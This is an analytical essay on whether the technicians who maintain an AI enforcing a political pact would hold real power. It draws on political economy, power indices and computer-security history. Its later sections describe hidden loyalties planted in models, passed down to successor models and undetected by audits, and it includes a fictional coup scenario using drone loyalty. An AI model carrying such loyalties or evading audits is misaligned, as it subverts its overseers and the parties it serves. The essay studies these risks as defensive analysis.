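# Who holds power when an AI enforces a political pact: its parties or its maintainers

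## A political pact enforced by an AI, and the case against it

A *pact* is a bargain between a ruler and the factions that keep him in power, who are together its *parties*. The ruler needs soldiers, officials and money, and he gets them by promising the factions a share of what power brings. An *AI enforcer* is an AI system that controls force, money or access and can use that control to carry out the pact's terms, even against one of the parties. Political scientists have long studied why such promises are hard to believe, and a few writers on AI have suggested that the parties could make them believable by handing enforcement to a machine. So far this is only a proposal.

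One objection to enforcing a political pact with an AI is that, if its maintainers can alter what it does, the parties may come to depend on them instead of on one another. A *maintainer* is anyone whose continuing work the AI needs, whether a developer, an engineer, an operator, a hardware supplier or a technical guard. Someone has to update the software, replace worn-out hardware and hold the passwords.

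### The commitment problem

A ruler and his supporters struggle to make bargains largely because the supporters must act first. A faction gives money and faces danger before he wins, and he rewards it only afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a faction values what it gives up at 40 and he promises it offices worth 50 once he has won, leaving aside the chance that he loses. Both sides would gain from the bargain. But once he has won, he gains nothing more by handing over the offices, so if nobody can punish him, he does better by keeping them. The faction can foresee this, so it withholds its support, and he loses a supporter he would gladly have rewarded. This is the *commitment problem*, in which others do not believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop him. It also harms a ruler who means to keep his word, as long as the faction cannot tell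 him from one who does not.

The threat of punishment can make a ruler's promises credible. If a faction he cheats can bring him down with probability *q*, and he would lose *L* by falling, then he keeps his word as long as *q* × *L* is larger than what he promised. With *q* at one in ten and *L* at 300, he can credibly promise anything below 30. That is enough to win over a faction that wants 20 for its support, but not the one that wants 40.

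Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, used a game-theoretic model to study this temptation to deny debts to past supporters. In the model, leaders who answer to no third party can credibly recruit only limited support. A leader can gain strength by organising his supporters into a court that could cause his downfall. In one class of equilibria, which Myerson calls global negotiation-proof, a leader without such a check recruits nobody.

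Appointing judges or calling a legislature to enforce the pact may not be enough, because such bodies end up responding to the interests of whoever appoints them, as Magaloni points out in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*. Magaloni's partial remedy is a ruling party that controls access to high office. The dictator gives up his absolute power to choose who joins the ruling clique, which gives ambitious people a reason to invest in the party instead of conspiring.

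That leaves the question open, since a ruler might ignore the party's rules about appointments as easily as he would ignore a court. In most of this literature, the threat of force is what restrains him. In Svolik's model, from *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the ruling coalition threatens a coup to deter the dictator from gaining power at its expense. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils ease the problem, partly by letting the dictator's allies see what he is doing, but that power-sharing succeeds only when a credible threat of rebellion backs it. Meng, in *Accessing the state*, traces that threat to the posts themselves, because elites in high government positions gather resources and followers of their own and over time become serious challengers to the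 incumbent.

This remedy is dangerous for the ruler, because a faction strong enough to punish him for cheating may also be strong enough to remove him when he hasn't cheated. He knows this, so he has little reason to trust supporters who grow strong, yet they have little reason to trust him if he keeps them weak. An AI enforcer is attractive because it might let the factions count on punishment for a breach without holding the weapons themselves.

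### The proposal

The clearest statement of the idea is a few sentences in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long Forethought paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would let people build institutions that last for millions of years. They think disagreement among rival actors is a much larger obstacle to such institutions than expense, and they suggest, explicitly as speculation, that the technology might itself reduce this obstacle. Groups with serious differences over values, if they were willing to compromise, could together design AI systems whose goals represent all of their interests, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce the compromise later. In this way, AI systems with arbitrary goals "could provide a solution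 to commitment problems".

The passage is about nations, and about humans and institutions in general, but the proposal would work roughly the same way for a ruler and his supporters. The parties would agree on terms, and each would send its own engineers to help build the system and check it for traps the others may have laid. They would then hand over the weapons and the accounts, so that no party could withhold another's share. Unlike a human judge, who may take a bribe or fear for his family, the enforcer would pursue only the goals its builders gave it, if they succeed. The parties could also keep the right to amend the terms by common consent, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for institutions that resist all change except from a few agreed sources.

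All of this depends on the parties believing that the system will do what they built it to do. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, classifies the ways advanced AI systems might make their commitments believable. The survey mostly covers promises between AI systems rather than promises to humans, but the parties to a pact would face many of the same difficulties.

A jointly built arbitrator is the closest thing to an enforcer in Leskelä's taxonomy. Agents that cannot read one another's intentions pool their resources to build a far more capable system that can. If several agents of similar ability take part, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased the result. Leskelä's arbitrator mainly verifies commitments, whereas the enforcer of a pact would also have to punish violations. The arbitrator takes a lot of resources to build, and the agents must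 keep supplying more so that it can stay ahead of them as they improve themselves.

The other extreme is a device so simple that anyone can see what it will do. Leskelä's example is a Soviet nuclear control system designed to ensure retaliation, which sensor readings alone could trigger. Automatic devices are credible but cope badly with the unexpected, and Leskelä thinks they could not represent most interesting contracts at all. A pact over offices and revenue seems to be one they could not represent.

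The other approaches fall somewhere between. Agents could open their internal workings to inspection, though systems trained by present methods may be as hard to read as human brains. They could build trust through a network, with two strangers dealing through a third agent that both can read. They could delegate the bargaining to an agent with different incentives, which helps only if outsiders can check those incentives. Or they could rely on reputation and later punishment, but this works less well as the stakes rise, because an agent that expects to wipe out its rivals has few future dealings to protect. Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in every approach but says some could compensate for one another's weaknesses.

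### A ruler, two factions and a team of engineers

Suppose a ruler, R, has won power with the help of two factions. Faction A has the loyalty of many officers, and faction B has money. R has promised each faction a fixed share of offices and state revenue. To ensure the promise is kept, all three give an enforcer control of the state payment system and the drones that guard the palace and the ministries.

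If R orders the arrest of A's ministers, the drones do not carry out the order. If he tries to divert B's revenue, the payment system sends it to B anyway. The same drones defend R if A's officers march on the palace. In theory, all three gain, because A and B can collect what R owes them without R having to arm them.

A team, M, maintains the enforcer. It fixes software faults, replaces worn parts, renews the credentials that drones use to recognise genuine commands, and retrains the system when something happens that the pact's makers did not foresee. M is not a party to the pact and has no share under it. In the third year, M installs an update and tells R, A and B that it closes a security hole. That may be true, but the update might also contain a rule that makes the drones ignore any order to detain a member of M, and nobody could discover this by looking at a drone.

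### The objection in five premises

The objection is that control over offices and revenue has passed to M. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. An enforcer that lasts needs upkeep by people.
2. Those people can change, stop or withhold what the enforcer does.
3. The parties cannot detect this and undo it in time.
4. The maintainers can act together, and they gain by it.
5. Nobody stands above the maintainers who is independent of the enforcer and needs no guarding.

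Therefore the maintainers hold the real power.

The objection applies even if the AI follows its instructions perfectly, because once M has rewritten them, it follows M's version just as perfectly. Engineering that makes an AI system more faithful to its goals does not answer the objection unless it also settles who can replace those goals.

The argument needs all five premises, as the example shows if each is removed in turn. If the enforcer could run without people, M could finish the job and leave. If M's work gave it no control over the enforcer's conduct, M would have little political power. If R's own staff could spot a bad update and restore the previous version within an hour, M could do harm only for that long. If M's engineers came from rival camps and each was ready to denounce the others, they might never be able to use their collective power over the enforcer. And if a court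 with its own guards and budget could imprison them, M would be much more like an ordinary contractor.

The court's separate guards and budget matter because M could interfere with a court whose salaries go through the payment system and whose doors the drones protect. A court that M can't interfere with is more useful to the parties, but then somebody has to make sure that it doesn't sell its judgments or take power for itself. This is why premise 5 requires a supervisor who needs no guarding. A critic could fairly ask whether any political arrangement has ever met such a demanding standard.

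Premise 4 also combines two claims, since people may be able to act together but not want to. And the premises don't fully establish the conclusion. M might be able to stop every payment in the country without being able to decide who gets paid, and it is not obvious that being able to stop payments counts as "real power".

### Who has raised related worries

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), come closest on the technical side. They warn that the leaders of an AI project could build *secret loyalties* into its systems, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group. In one of their scenarios, a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves heads a centralised American project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them plant a loyalty to himself in every later system. Outside testers miss it because no other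 organisation matches the project's abilities. The armed forces then deploy drones and communication networks with the same loyalty, and when the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

The scenario is only an illustration of how technicians could change what armed systems do (premise 2) without anyone noticing in time (premise 3). In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system undetected would still be very difficult. Reeves also gains control by building the systems rather than maintaining them, and he takes over a state, whereas M would take over a bargain. He needs no accomplices, so the question of whether maintainers can act together hardly arises. Davidson and colleagues also do not share the pessimism of premise 5. They believe that countermeasures such as audits, several independent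 suppliers and divided command could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them started at once.

Even dictators have always relied on other people, and this has spread power around. Davidson and colleagues mainly fear that AI will free a leader from that reliance, whereas the objection concerns the people he would still need.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a post on an online forum, describes a scenario in which DARPA, the American military research agency, develops the first superintelligence and the head of its training programme decides to seize power. On this view, neither the president nor Congress could do much about it, because the AI could defeat the army. The post also considers a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy, which is in effect an enforcer whose pact is a constitution. A small group would still control its training, and the hope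 is that its members do not yet have enough power to prevent oversight during that time. This is a small-scale version of premises 2 and 5, but the post covers only the initial training and not the years of upkeep that follow. It does show a drawback of shutting the maintainers out, since an AI that resists all later correction on some point also resists the correction of its designers' mistakes.

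One reader replied that seizing power is not in DARPA's culture, that people in government would probably step in before the project got that far, and that Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not seize power either. These objections are about motive and supervision, so they would count against premises 4 and 5 if the reader is right about how such organisations behave.

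Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks "who controls those who control the AI" and cites Juvenal's ancient version of the question. The controllers he has in mind are a new economic and political elite, a much larger group than the technicians who look after one system. He also says that a concentrated AI industry could deny a country access to critical applications, which he compares to a national strike. M could do something similar on a smaller scale.

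None of these writers combines the five premises or applies them to the enforcer of a pact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who proposed such an enforcer, would reject premise 1, because they assume that AI systems could do every task an institution needs to survive, which would leave M with no work.

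## What it means to hold power over an enforcer

The "real power" in the objection's conclusion could mean M's ability to stop the enforcer, turn it to M's own purposes, choose the next ruler, or govern the country. Each claim needs different evidence, and readers can easily mistake an argument that M can stop the enforcer for an argument that M can govern the country.

### Four kinds of power

*Blocking power* is the ability to stop the enforcer or withhold a service it needs. To test whether M has it, suppose that M's whole staff stops working tomorrow. If the drones or the payments fail before the parties can find somebody else to do the work, M has blocking power, and the longer the failure lasts, the more blocking power M has.

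*Redirecting power* is the ability to make the enforcer serve ends other than the pact's. M has it if M can make the enforcer do something the pact forbids, such as sending B's revenue to an account that M chooses, and can keep it doing so for long enough to matter. Engineers who can switch a system off may be unable to redirect it, for example if they have keys to the building but no access to the code.

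A *kingmaker* can decide who rules without being able to rule, as some palace guards did. To test whether M is a kingmaker, suppose R and the leader of A both claim the palace and are evenly matched. M qualifies if its backing decides which of them wins but its own chief would lose if he claimed the palace himself. M then faces the commitment problem too, unless it keeps some hold over the winner.

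*Ruling* means deciding the continuing business of government, including who gets offices, what the state spends and whom it arrests. M rules, with or without the title, if its decisions on most of these matters take effect year after year, even when R, A and B all disagree.

Anyone who can redirect an enforcer can normally block it too, by ordering it to do nothing. But being able to block it isn't enough to redirect it. If M threatens to stop the payments unless the parties change the orders, M is bargaining, and the parties may refuse.

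An electrician who can cut the power to a palace has blocking power until someone starts a generator or sends for another electrician. He can't redirect anything, because switching the power on and off won't move revenue from one faction to another. During a coup, however, if the two sides were evenly matched and the guards relied on their radios, he might decide who rules by cutting the power. He would then be a kingmaker for perhaps an hour, but it would be odd to conclude that the palace electricians had been running the country.

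A central bank's database administrator is a harder case, because he may be able to edit the records of who has how much money. Suppose he inflates a friend's balance. This is redirecting power, but it probably lasts only until somebody compares the bank's records with those of the commercial banks. The governors can then reverse the entry and call the police. He also has no say over interest rates. False entries by an administrator of the enforcer's payment system could be harder to correct, because the enforcer also controls the drones. If the drones act on a false record before anybody checks it, restoring the record won't undo what they did.

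### Formal and real authority

In the example, R, A and B keep every legal right over the enforcer and M has none. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone in M's position can still end up deciding. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, and attributes the gap between them to differences in information.

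In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent recommends one. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal succeeds, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the agent recommended. If she fails, she approves his recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse. Let *E* be the probability that she informs herself and *e* the probability that he does. His recommendation decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

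Suppose the parties' joint review office understands 20% of proposed updates and M understands 90%. M then decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the updates, although it has no right to decide any of them. If the office understood 40%, M's share would fall to 54%.

How much the parties lose from this depends on how closely M's aims match theirs. Let *B* be the value to the principal of her favourite project, and α the fraction of that value she gets on average when the agent gets his way. Her gain from informing herself is (1 − α*e*) × *B*. With *e* at 0.9, this is 0.55 of *B* if α is 0.5, but only 0.19 of *B* if α is 0.9. So the parties have least reason to check a team that is competent and has mostly shared their interests. If such a team's aims changed, it would be well placed to act against the parties' interests unnoticed.

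Overload and urgency also shift real authority towards the agent. A principal with too many activities to supervise learns less about each, and in Aghion and Tirole's model she approves proposals with less checking when they will lose their value sooner. Security updates are urgent in this way because the hole stays open during review, and M is usually the one telling the parties how urgent the update is.

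Having three parties instead of one could make M easier or harder to supervise. Each party may leave the checking to the others, since it would do all the work of its own checking but share the benefit. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent may be able to play several principals against each other. But principals with conflicting aims may have more reason to find things out for themselves, and R, A and B have plenty of reason to doubt what the others tell them.

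Real authority in this sense is weaker than redirecting power. Aghion and Tirole's principal can always reverse her subordinate's decision, and she approves proposals blindly only because they are, on average, good enough for her. M's update, by contrast, might contain a rule that stops the parties from restoring the previous version. If they thought this likely, they would do better to reject updates they couldn't read, even though that would leave the security holes open. M has redirecting power only if it can get the parties to accept an update that they would have rejected had they understood it, and that they can't undo in time.

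Power over an enforcer is hard to measure from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule an agent, while allowing for proposals he never makes because he expects to be overruled. They also suggest looking at whom people in the organisation court. If the leaders of A and B both start inviting M's chief engineer to dinner, they probably think he can help them.

### Hold-up and the engineer nobody can replace

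M can also get its way by threatening to stop work. In a *hold-up*, a supplier who is hard to replace demands more once the buyer depends on him. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of an owner who has installed a printing press to serve one publisher for $5,500 a day. If the publisher can't quickly get another press, the owner can demand more by claiming breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, which the publisher would find hard to disprove in court.

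The publisher can do the same to the owner. If the next-best customer would pay only $3,500, the publisher can claim poor sales and push the price down towards that figure, because the owner has already installed the press. M's engineers could be in the owner's position. The skills they spent years building on one enforcer may be worth little to any other employer, which would give the parties some leverage over them in return.

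The more a stoppage would cost the parties, the more M can demand. Suppose a stoppage would cost them 10 a week, and replacing M would take eight weeks and cost 20 in training. They would then pay M up to 100 to keep working. With a standby team that could take over in a week, they would pay at most 10. Standby capacity costs money, though, and Klein and colleagues count it among the real costs of hold-up, because buyers may pay for facilities that would otherwise not be worth having.

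Timing also matters. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't, and suggest this may be because a book can wait for another printer. An enforcer is more like a newspaper, because its repairs can be urgent. If the drones stop recognising genuine commands on the night A's officers march on the palace, R can't wait until next month for a new team to fix them.

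The parties can be held up even though they own the enforcer. An owner can dismiss an employee who neglects a machine, but Klein and colleagues point out that an employee with a special ability to maintain it can still cheat the owner. Suppose that after ten years only one engineer in M understands how the enforcer works. He has strong blocking power and can ask a high price for staying. He also has real authority over most updates, since nobody else can judge them.

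The engineer has a reason to keep things that way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a well-informed agent whose aims differ from the principal's does better if she stays ignorant, so he withholds information that would help her check. The engineer might do this by never getting round to writing the documentation.

In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales describe what can happen when owners notice this kind of dependence late. Investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, taking many key executives and some important clients with him. Rajan and Zingales argue that directors who wanted more of the profits for shareholders should have involved themselves much earlier in deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients. The parties to a pact could likewise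 decide from the start who in M trains whom and who knows which part of the system.

The engineer's position is weaker than Saatchi's in one way, because he can't take the drones and the accounts with him when he leaves. His knowledge gives him redirecting power only if he can install an update without anybody else's approval. He is also one man, and R could lock him up. That threat would deter him much less if he had already installed the hidden rule that protects M's members from arrest. The rule doesn't move any revenue or appoint anybody to office, but it removes much of what held him back from doing those things later.

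### What a maintainer's consent is worth

The parties might respond by requiring more people to approve each change. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposed a way to measure how such rules divide power. The method considers every order in which a committee's members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, exactly one member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's index is the share of orders in which that member does this, so the indices add up to 1.

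Suppose any two of R, A and B can change the enforcer's orders. The three players can join in six possible sequences. The second to join always completes the pair needed to change the orders, and each player is second in two of the six sequences, so each has an index of 1/3.

Now suppose M must also consent. M's consent is decisive when at least two parties have joined before it, so M must come third or fourth among the four players. It does so in 12 of the 24 orderings, which gives M 1/2 of the power and each party 1/6. The parties may have thought of M's signature as a technical check. Shapley and Shubik warn that a voting system can contain a hidden bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected, and this looks like an example.

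The result changes again with two teams. If one team's signature is enough, a team is decisive only when at least two parties have joined before it and the other team hasn't, which happens in 18 of 120 orderings. If both teams must sign, a team is decisive when at least two parties and the other team have joined before it, which happens in 42 of 120.

| Who must agree to a change | Each party | Each team | All teams together |
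|---|---|---|---|
| Any two parties | 0.33 | none | none |
| Any two parties and M | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any two parties and either of two rival teams | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Any two parties and both teams | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A second team weakens maintainers if it can substitute for the first, but strengthens them as a class if it gains its own veto. With a second veto, M's index falls from 0.50 to 0.35, so M might well object, even though the two teams together now have 0.70. A substitute weakens maintainers only if the teams are real rivals, because two teams that always act together amount to a single team with an index of 0.50.

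The same thing happens inside one team. Shapley and Shubik note that where a change needs the approval of several bodies, making one body easier to block increases its share of the power. Suppose M consists of three engineers. If any one of them can sign for M, together they have 0.2 of the power. If two must sign, a simple form of threshold control, they have 0.5, and if all three must sign, they have 0.8. Requiring every engineer to approve every update would make it harder for one of them to push through a bad update alone, but it would also give each of them a veto over repairs the parties want.

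But these numbers measure power over changes to the orders, and if M refuses a change, the existing orders stay in force. If those orders still match the pact as the parties wrote it, M's veto protects the pact. A walkout that stops the drones is a much more serious threat to the pact, and the index for changes doesn't measure it. An index of 0.50 also doesn't give M redirecting power, because M still needs two parties to agree before anything changes.

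The index also assumes that everybody follows the rules. An engineer who secretly installs an update never joins a coalition, and an officer with a gun can force the engineer to give a signature he would have refused. The index leaves out legitimacy. Soldiers and officials might obey R because they regard him as the rightful ruler, while nobody thinks a technician has any right to command. It ignores the consequences of refusing, though an engineer who refuses may lose his job or go to prison. It also weights every ordering equally, even though R may be far more willing to side with B than with A.

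### Whether running the infrastructure amounts to governing

Some writers would find these distinctions too fine because they think whoever runs the infrastructure governs. Stanger (2026) comes close to this view in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. The leading AI firms train the models, own the infrastructure and revise the rules of use unilaterally, and Stanger calls the resulting structure authoritarian whatever the firms intend. Moving the AI to hardware that the user owns doesn't help if the vendor can still revise its permissions, because the vendor's control still takes priority over the user's.

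The point about permissions is strong, and it applies to the enforcer. Even if R, A and B kept every drone and server in their own buildings, M would have redirecting power if it could change the permissions from elsewhere and they couldn't change them back. Deciding who may use a service instead gives a firm blocking power over people who depend on it. That can be a great deal of power without being government.

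Stanger's historical comparison is the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people. The Company ruled because it did these things itself. It would not have ruled if it had only maintained the equipment of a state that did them. M would be in a similar position only if it could direct the enforcer's force and money across most of the business of government, and keep doing so after the parties found out. The British Crown eventually stepped in, so even a company with its own armies was not beyond outside control.

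Stanger also writes that "who creates and governs the system is more important than who operates it". This fits the distinctions better than the broader claim because it separates the people who set a system's rules from those who keep it running. An operator who can't change the rules may still be able to stop the system, but he has little power of any kind if several others could quickly take over the work.

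Stanger considers portability the most important remedy. It lets users move to another provider and take their accumulated data with them, which in the terms of the index gives them substitutes. Portability would be harder to arrange for a pact. A single user can leave whenever he likes, but R, A and B need an enforcer that covers all three, so they would have to move together. If the move required unanimous consent, M could prevent it by winning over one of them.

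## What each kind of upkeep allows a maintainer to change

M does many kinds of work. The team that installed the suspicious update in the third year also changes batteries, looks after the generators and renews passwords, and most of these jobs would never let anyone add a secret rule to the drones. So premise 2, that maintainers can change or stop what the enforcer does, is true in a much stronger sense of some maintainers than of others. Premise 3, that the parties can't detect a change and undo it in time, depends on which layer of the system M changed and what the parties can compare it with.

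### The layers of a deployed system

The core of the enforcer is an AI model, a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, that training has adjusted. To do anything, the file needs computers to run on, electricity, software to feed it information and pass on its commands, and the drones and payment system that carry them out.

Whoever supplies the electricity can cut it off, and everybody will notice within seconds. The technicians who provide cooling, spare parts and new chips can also stop the enforcer but not redirect it. A chip's designer has more power because he writes the low-level code inside it. But that code handles streams of numbers without any indication of which ones represent A's ministers, so it would probably be more useful for letting an intruder in than for favouring a faction directly.

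A mechanic can ground the drones he services. Someone who updates their onboard software can do more, because that software turns the enforcer's commands into movement and could be changed to follow someone else's. M might not need to alter every drone. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10% of a force could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a chaotic constitutional crisis. His figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and whether it applies to an enforcer would depend on the pact's instructions for the other drones when two people claim the palace.

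Drones also need a way to recognise genuine orders. A *signing key* is a secret number that lets its holder mark an order or an update as genuine. Someone has to store the keys, renew those that expire and cancel any that thieves have copied. If M holds a key, it can redirect any machine that accepts the key, or block the machine by letting the key expire. A false order with a valid mark looks exactly like a genuine one. To find it, the parties would have to compare the orders the drones received with a record of those the enforcer issued, and someone other than M must keep that record.

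Whoever maintains the data feeds can redirect the enforcer without touching the model. The enforcer detects breaches using payment records, cameras and staff lists, which people must repair and correct. Suppose a clerk enters a false report that A's officers have left their barracks with their weapons. The drones may then move against the officers, even though the enforcer has applied the pact correctly to the data it received. A's leaders would know almost at once that the report was false. But if the clerk instead left out a few of R's smaller breaches, B might not notice the missing money for years.

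*Standing instructions* are text that the model reads before each decision, such as the terms of the pact in ordinary language. Changing one sentence could redirect the enforcer, but this is also the easiest layer to check. Anyone can read the text, and a computer can quickly compare it with the agreed version. This check works only if the parties see the text the model actually reads, not a copy supplied by M. The software that runs the model is harder to check. It needs frequent security fixes, and whoever controls it can change what goes into the model or what comes out, even if the model and its instructions are unchanged.

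The weights need little care beyond storage and backup. The parties can compute a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anybody alters even one number, so they would discover an unauthorised swap as soon as they checked. The fingerprint is much less useful after retraining, when M adjusts the weights with new examples, because retraining always changes it, whether or not M has added something of its own.

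Nobody has built an enforcer, so the times in the last column are estimates. They assume the parties have some technical staff of their own.

| Layer | Upkeep it needs | What access gives | When the parties would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel, grid repairs, generators | Blocking | Within seconds |
| Chips and data centres | Cooling, spare parts, replacement | Blocking; some redirecting for the chip's designer | Within minutes for a shutdown; perhaps never for a flaw in a chip |
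| Drones and other machines | Batteries, repairs, onboard software | Blocking for mechanics; both for whoever updates the software | At the next inspection, or when a drone disobeys |
| Signing keys | Storage, renewal, cancellation | Both | Within hours with an independent record of orders; otherwise after the damage |
| Data feeds | Sensor repairs, corrections | Both | Within hours for a false alarm; after years for small omissions |
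| Standing instructions | Revision when terms change | Both | Within minutes, if they check the text in use |
| Software that runs the model | Security fixes, new versions | Both | After days or months |
| Model weights | Storage, backup | Both | At the next fingerprint check |
| Training and retraining | New examples, testing | Both | Possibly not until the change takes effect |

The objection therefore applies most strongly to the few people who retrain the model, write the software around it or hold the keys. Most other maintainers can only stop the enforcer, and the parties would soon know if they did.

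### Why reading the code is not enough

Requiring M to hand over the code of every update, so that the parties' own engineers can read it, can fail as a safeguard. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into the instructions that a computer runs. Reviewers usually read the source code, so they may miss anything that the compiler adds. Thompson described a compiler that added instructions whenever it translated the Unix login program, so that the program would accept either the correct password or one that he knew. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the login program's source code, but would find the trick immediately by reading the compiler's source code.

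Thompson removed that evidence too. A compiler is a program, and programmers normally use the old version to translate the new one. He added a second rule that made the compiler insert both rules into the new version whenever it translated its own source code. Once he had installed this compiler, he could delete both rules from the source code, and every new version built with it would still contain them. The login program would keep accepting his password, with "no trace in source anywhere".

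Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code written by someone they don't trust. He could have planted the flaw in other tools or in hardware microcode, and he warned that such flaws become harder to detect the closer they are to the hardware.

*Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes posted online, reports that Thompson confirmed carrying out the trick inside his own organisation. According to the notes, someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a mistake in the hidden code. The department rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, which unintentionally stopped the hidden code from copying itself. *Ken Thompson*, a blog post by jpluimers (2016), adds that viruses have since infected compilers, including that of the Delphi programming language in 2009. These are weak sources,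 but the story of the extra byte suggests that a change can be invisible in the source code and still have noticeable side effects.

David Wheeler proposed the best-known countermeasure to the attack in Thompson's lecture, and it can detect flaws that reading the source code misses. A second compiler, from an unrelated supplier, translates the suspect compiler's source code. The result then translates the same source code again, and under suitable conditions this should produce an exact copy of the suspect compiler. If the two differ, something is wrong. If they match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code, unless both suppliers planted the same flaw.

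This helps with the enforcer's ordinary software but not much with the model. Training produces a model's weights, so there is no source code for them that reviewers could read. Repeating the training to check the weights would be expensive, and two runs with the same examples often produce slightly different weights. The parties would have to examine the training examples, the weights or the model's behaviour instead.

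### Secret loyalties and the next generation

The parties might miss some changes, such as a secret loyalty in the model. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI project, though it could also be a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary. In a pact, the model might be secretly loyal to M's chief engineer, or to a party that has bribed him.

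They thought it would be hard to insert such a loyalty unnoticed in 2025, partly because colleagues would probably notice the large amount of technical work required, and partly because AI systems were then capable only of basic deception that was easy to discover. They expected both obstacles to shrink. More advanced systems could hide a loyalty better, although detection methods would improve too. Once AI systems do most AI research, a leader could have them insert the loyalty without involving any human colleague. Auditors might also have too little access to the project's models and training data.

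The loyalty could then pass from one generation to the next, as it does in the Reeves scenario. Each model that helps build its successor, for instance by writing training examples or code, can add the same loyalty, until a descendant is running military equipment. Davidson and colleagues point out that a strict audit when the army buys the system could come too late, because the disloyal systems may already have worked inside the project for a long time and could work hard to pass the tests.

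This is similar to Thompson's compiler, with an AI model in the compiler's place. Suppose M uses an AI assistant to write patches and training examples for the enforcer. The parties might inspect the enforcer carefully but never think to inspect the assistant. They might dismiss everyone in M and hire a new team that kept using the same assistant. Someone who no longer worked there would then have redirecting power.

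### How well auditors find hidden objectives

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in language models to see whether others could find it. The best-known early experiment is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how they trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in certain circumstances, such as when the model's instructions mentioned a particular year. The behaviour survived further safety training. According to the summary of the study in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), training designed to provoke and correct the behaviour could even teach a model to hide it better.

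Later researchers had more success by looking inside such models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The best tests correctly ranked a case of misbehaviour against an ordinary case more than 99% of the time. A scanner that searches for a hidden trigger flagged 36 of 41 models that experimenters had trained to give a fixed response, and none of 13 clean models. These models were fairly small, though, and the scanner may miss behaviour that depends on context, as a loyalty to M probably would.

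Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something closer to a secret loyalty. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users who already held extreme views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician. The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and almost never with other politicians or ordinary users. Lamerton and Roger then tried to uncover the loyalty with five kinds of questioning, making thirty attempts with each kind on each model. No attempt worked when the auditor didn't know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew the circumstances that triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, between 0% and 17% of attempts worked, depending on the model and the method.

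The parties to a pact would be in the better-informed position, because they would suspect M, and perhaps one another, from the start. The 17% success rate means that five of thirty attempts found something, so a persistent auditor using the right method might well see a sign of the loyalty. But Lamerton and Roger confirmed these successes by hand, knowing what they had planted. The parties would have to decide without that knowledge whether a strange answer was evidence of a plot.

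Checking the training examples worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 sampled conversations for how worrying they were. When planted material made up 12.5% of the training mix, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was planted, which would still give investigators somewhere to start. But auditors may not have the examples. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, considers auditors who hold a model's weights but not its training data, which an attacker might have deleted. The parties could require M to give each of them a copy of every example before retraining begins.

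Lamerton and Roger warn that innocuous-looking data could defeat even checks of this kind, citing experiments in which models passed on traits through such data. Those experiments also make it more plausible that one generation of models could pass a loyalty to the next, though they don't show a whole chain of generations doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI auditor investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the auditor could only hold ordinary conversations, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to produce a wide variety of prompts. The success rate also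 depended heavily on the training method. Averaged across all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

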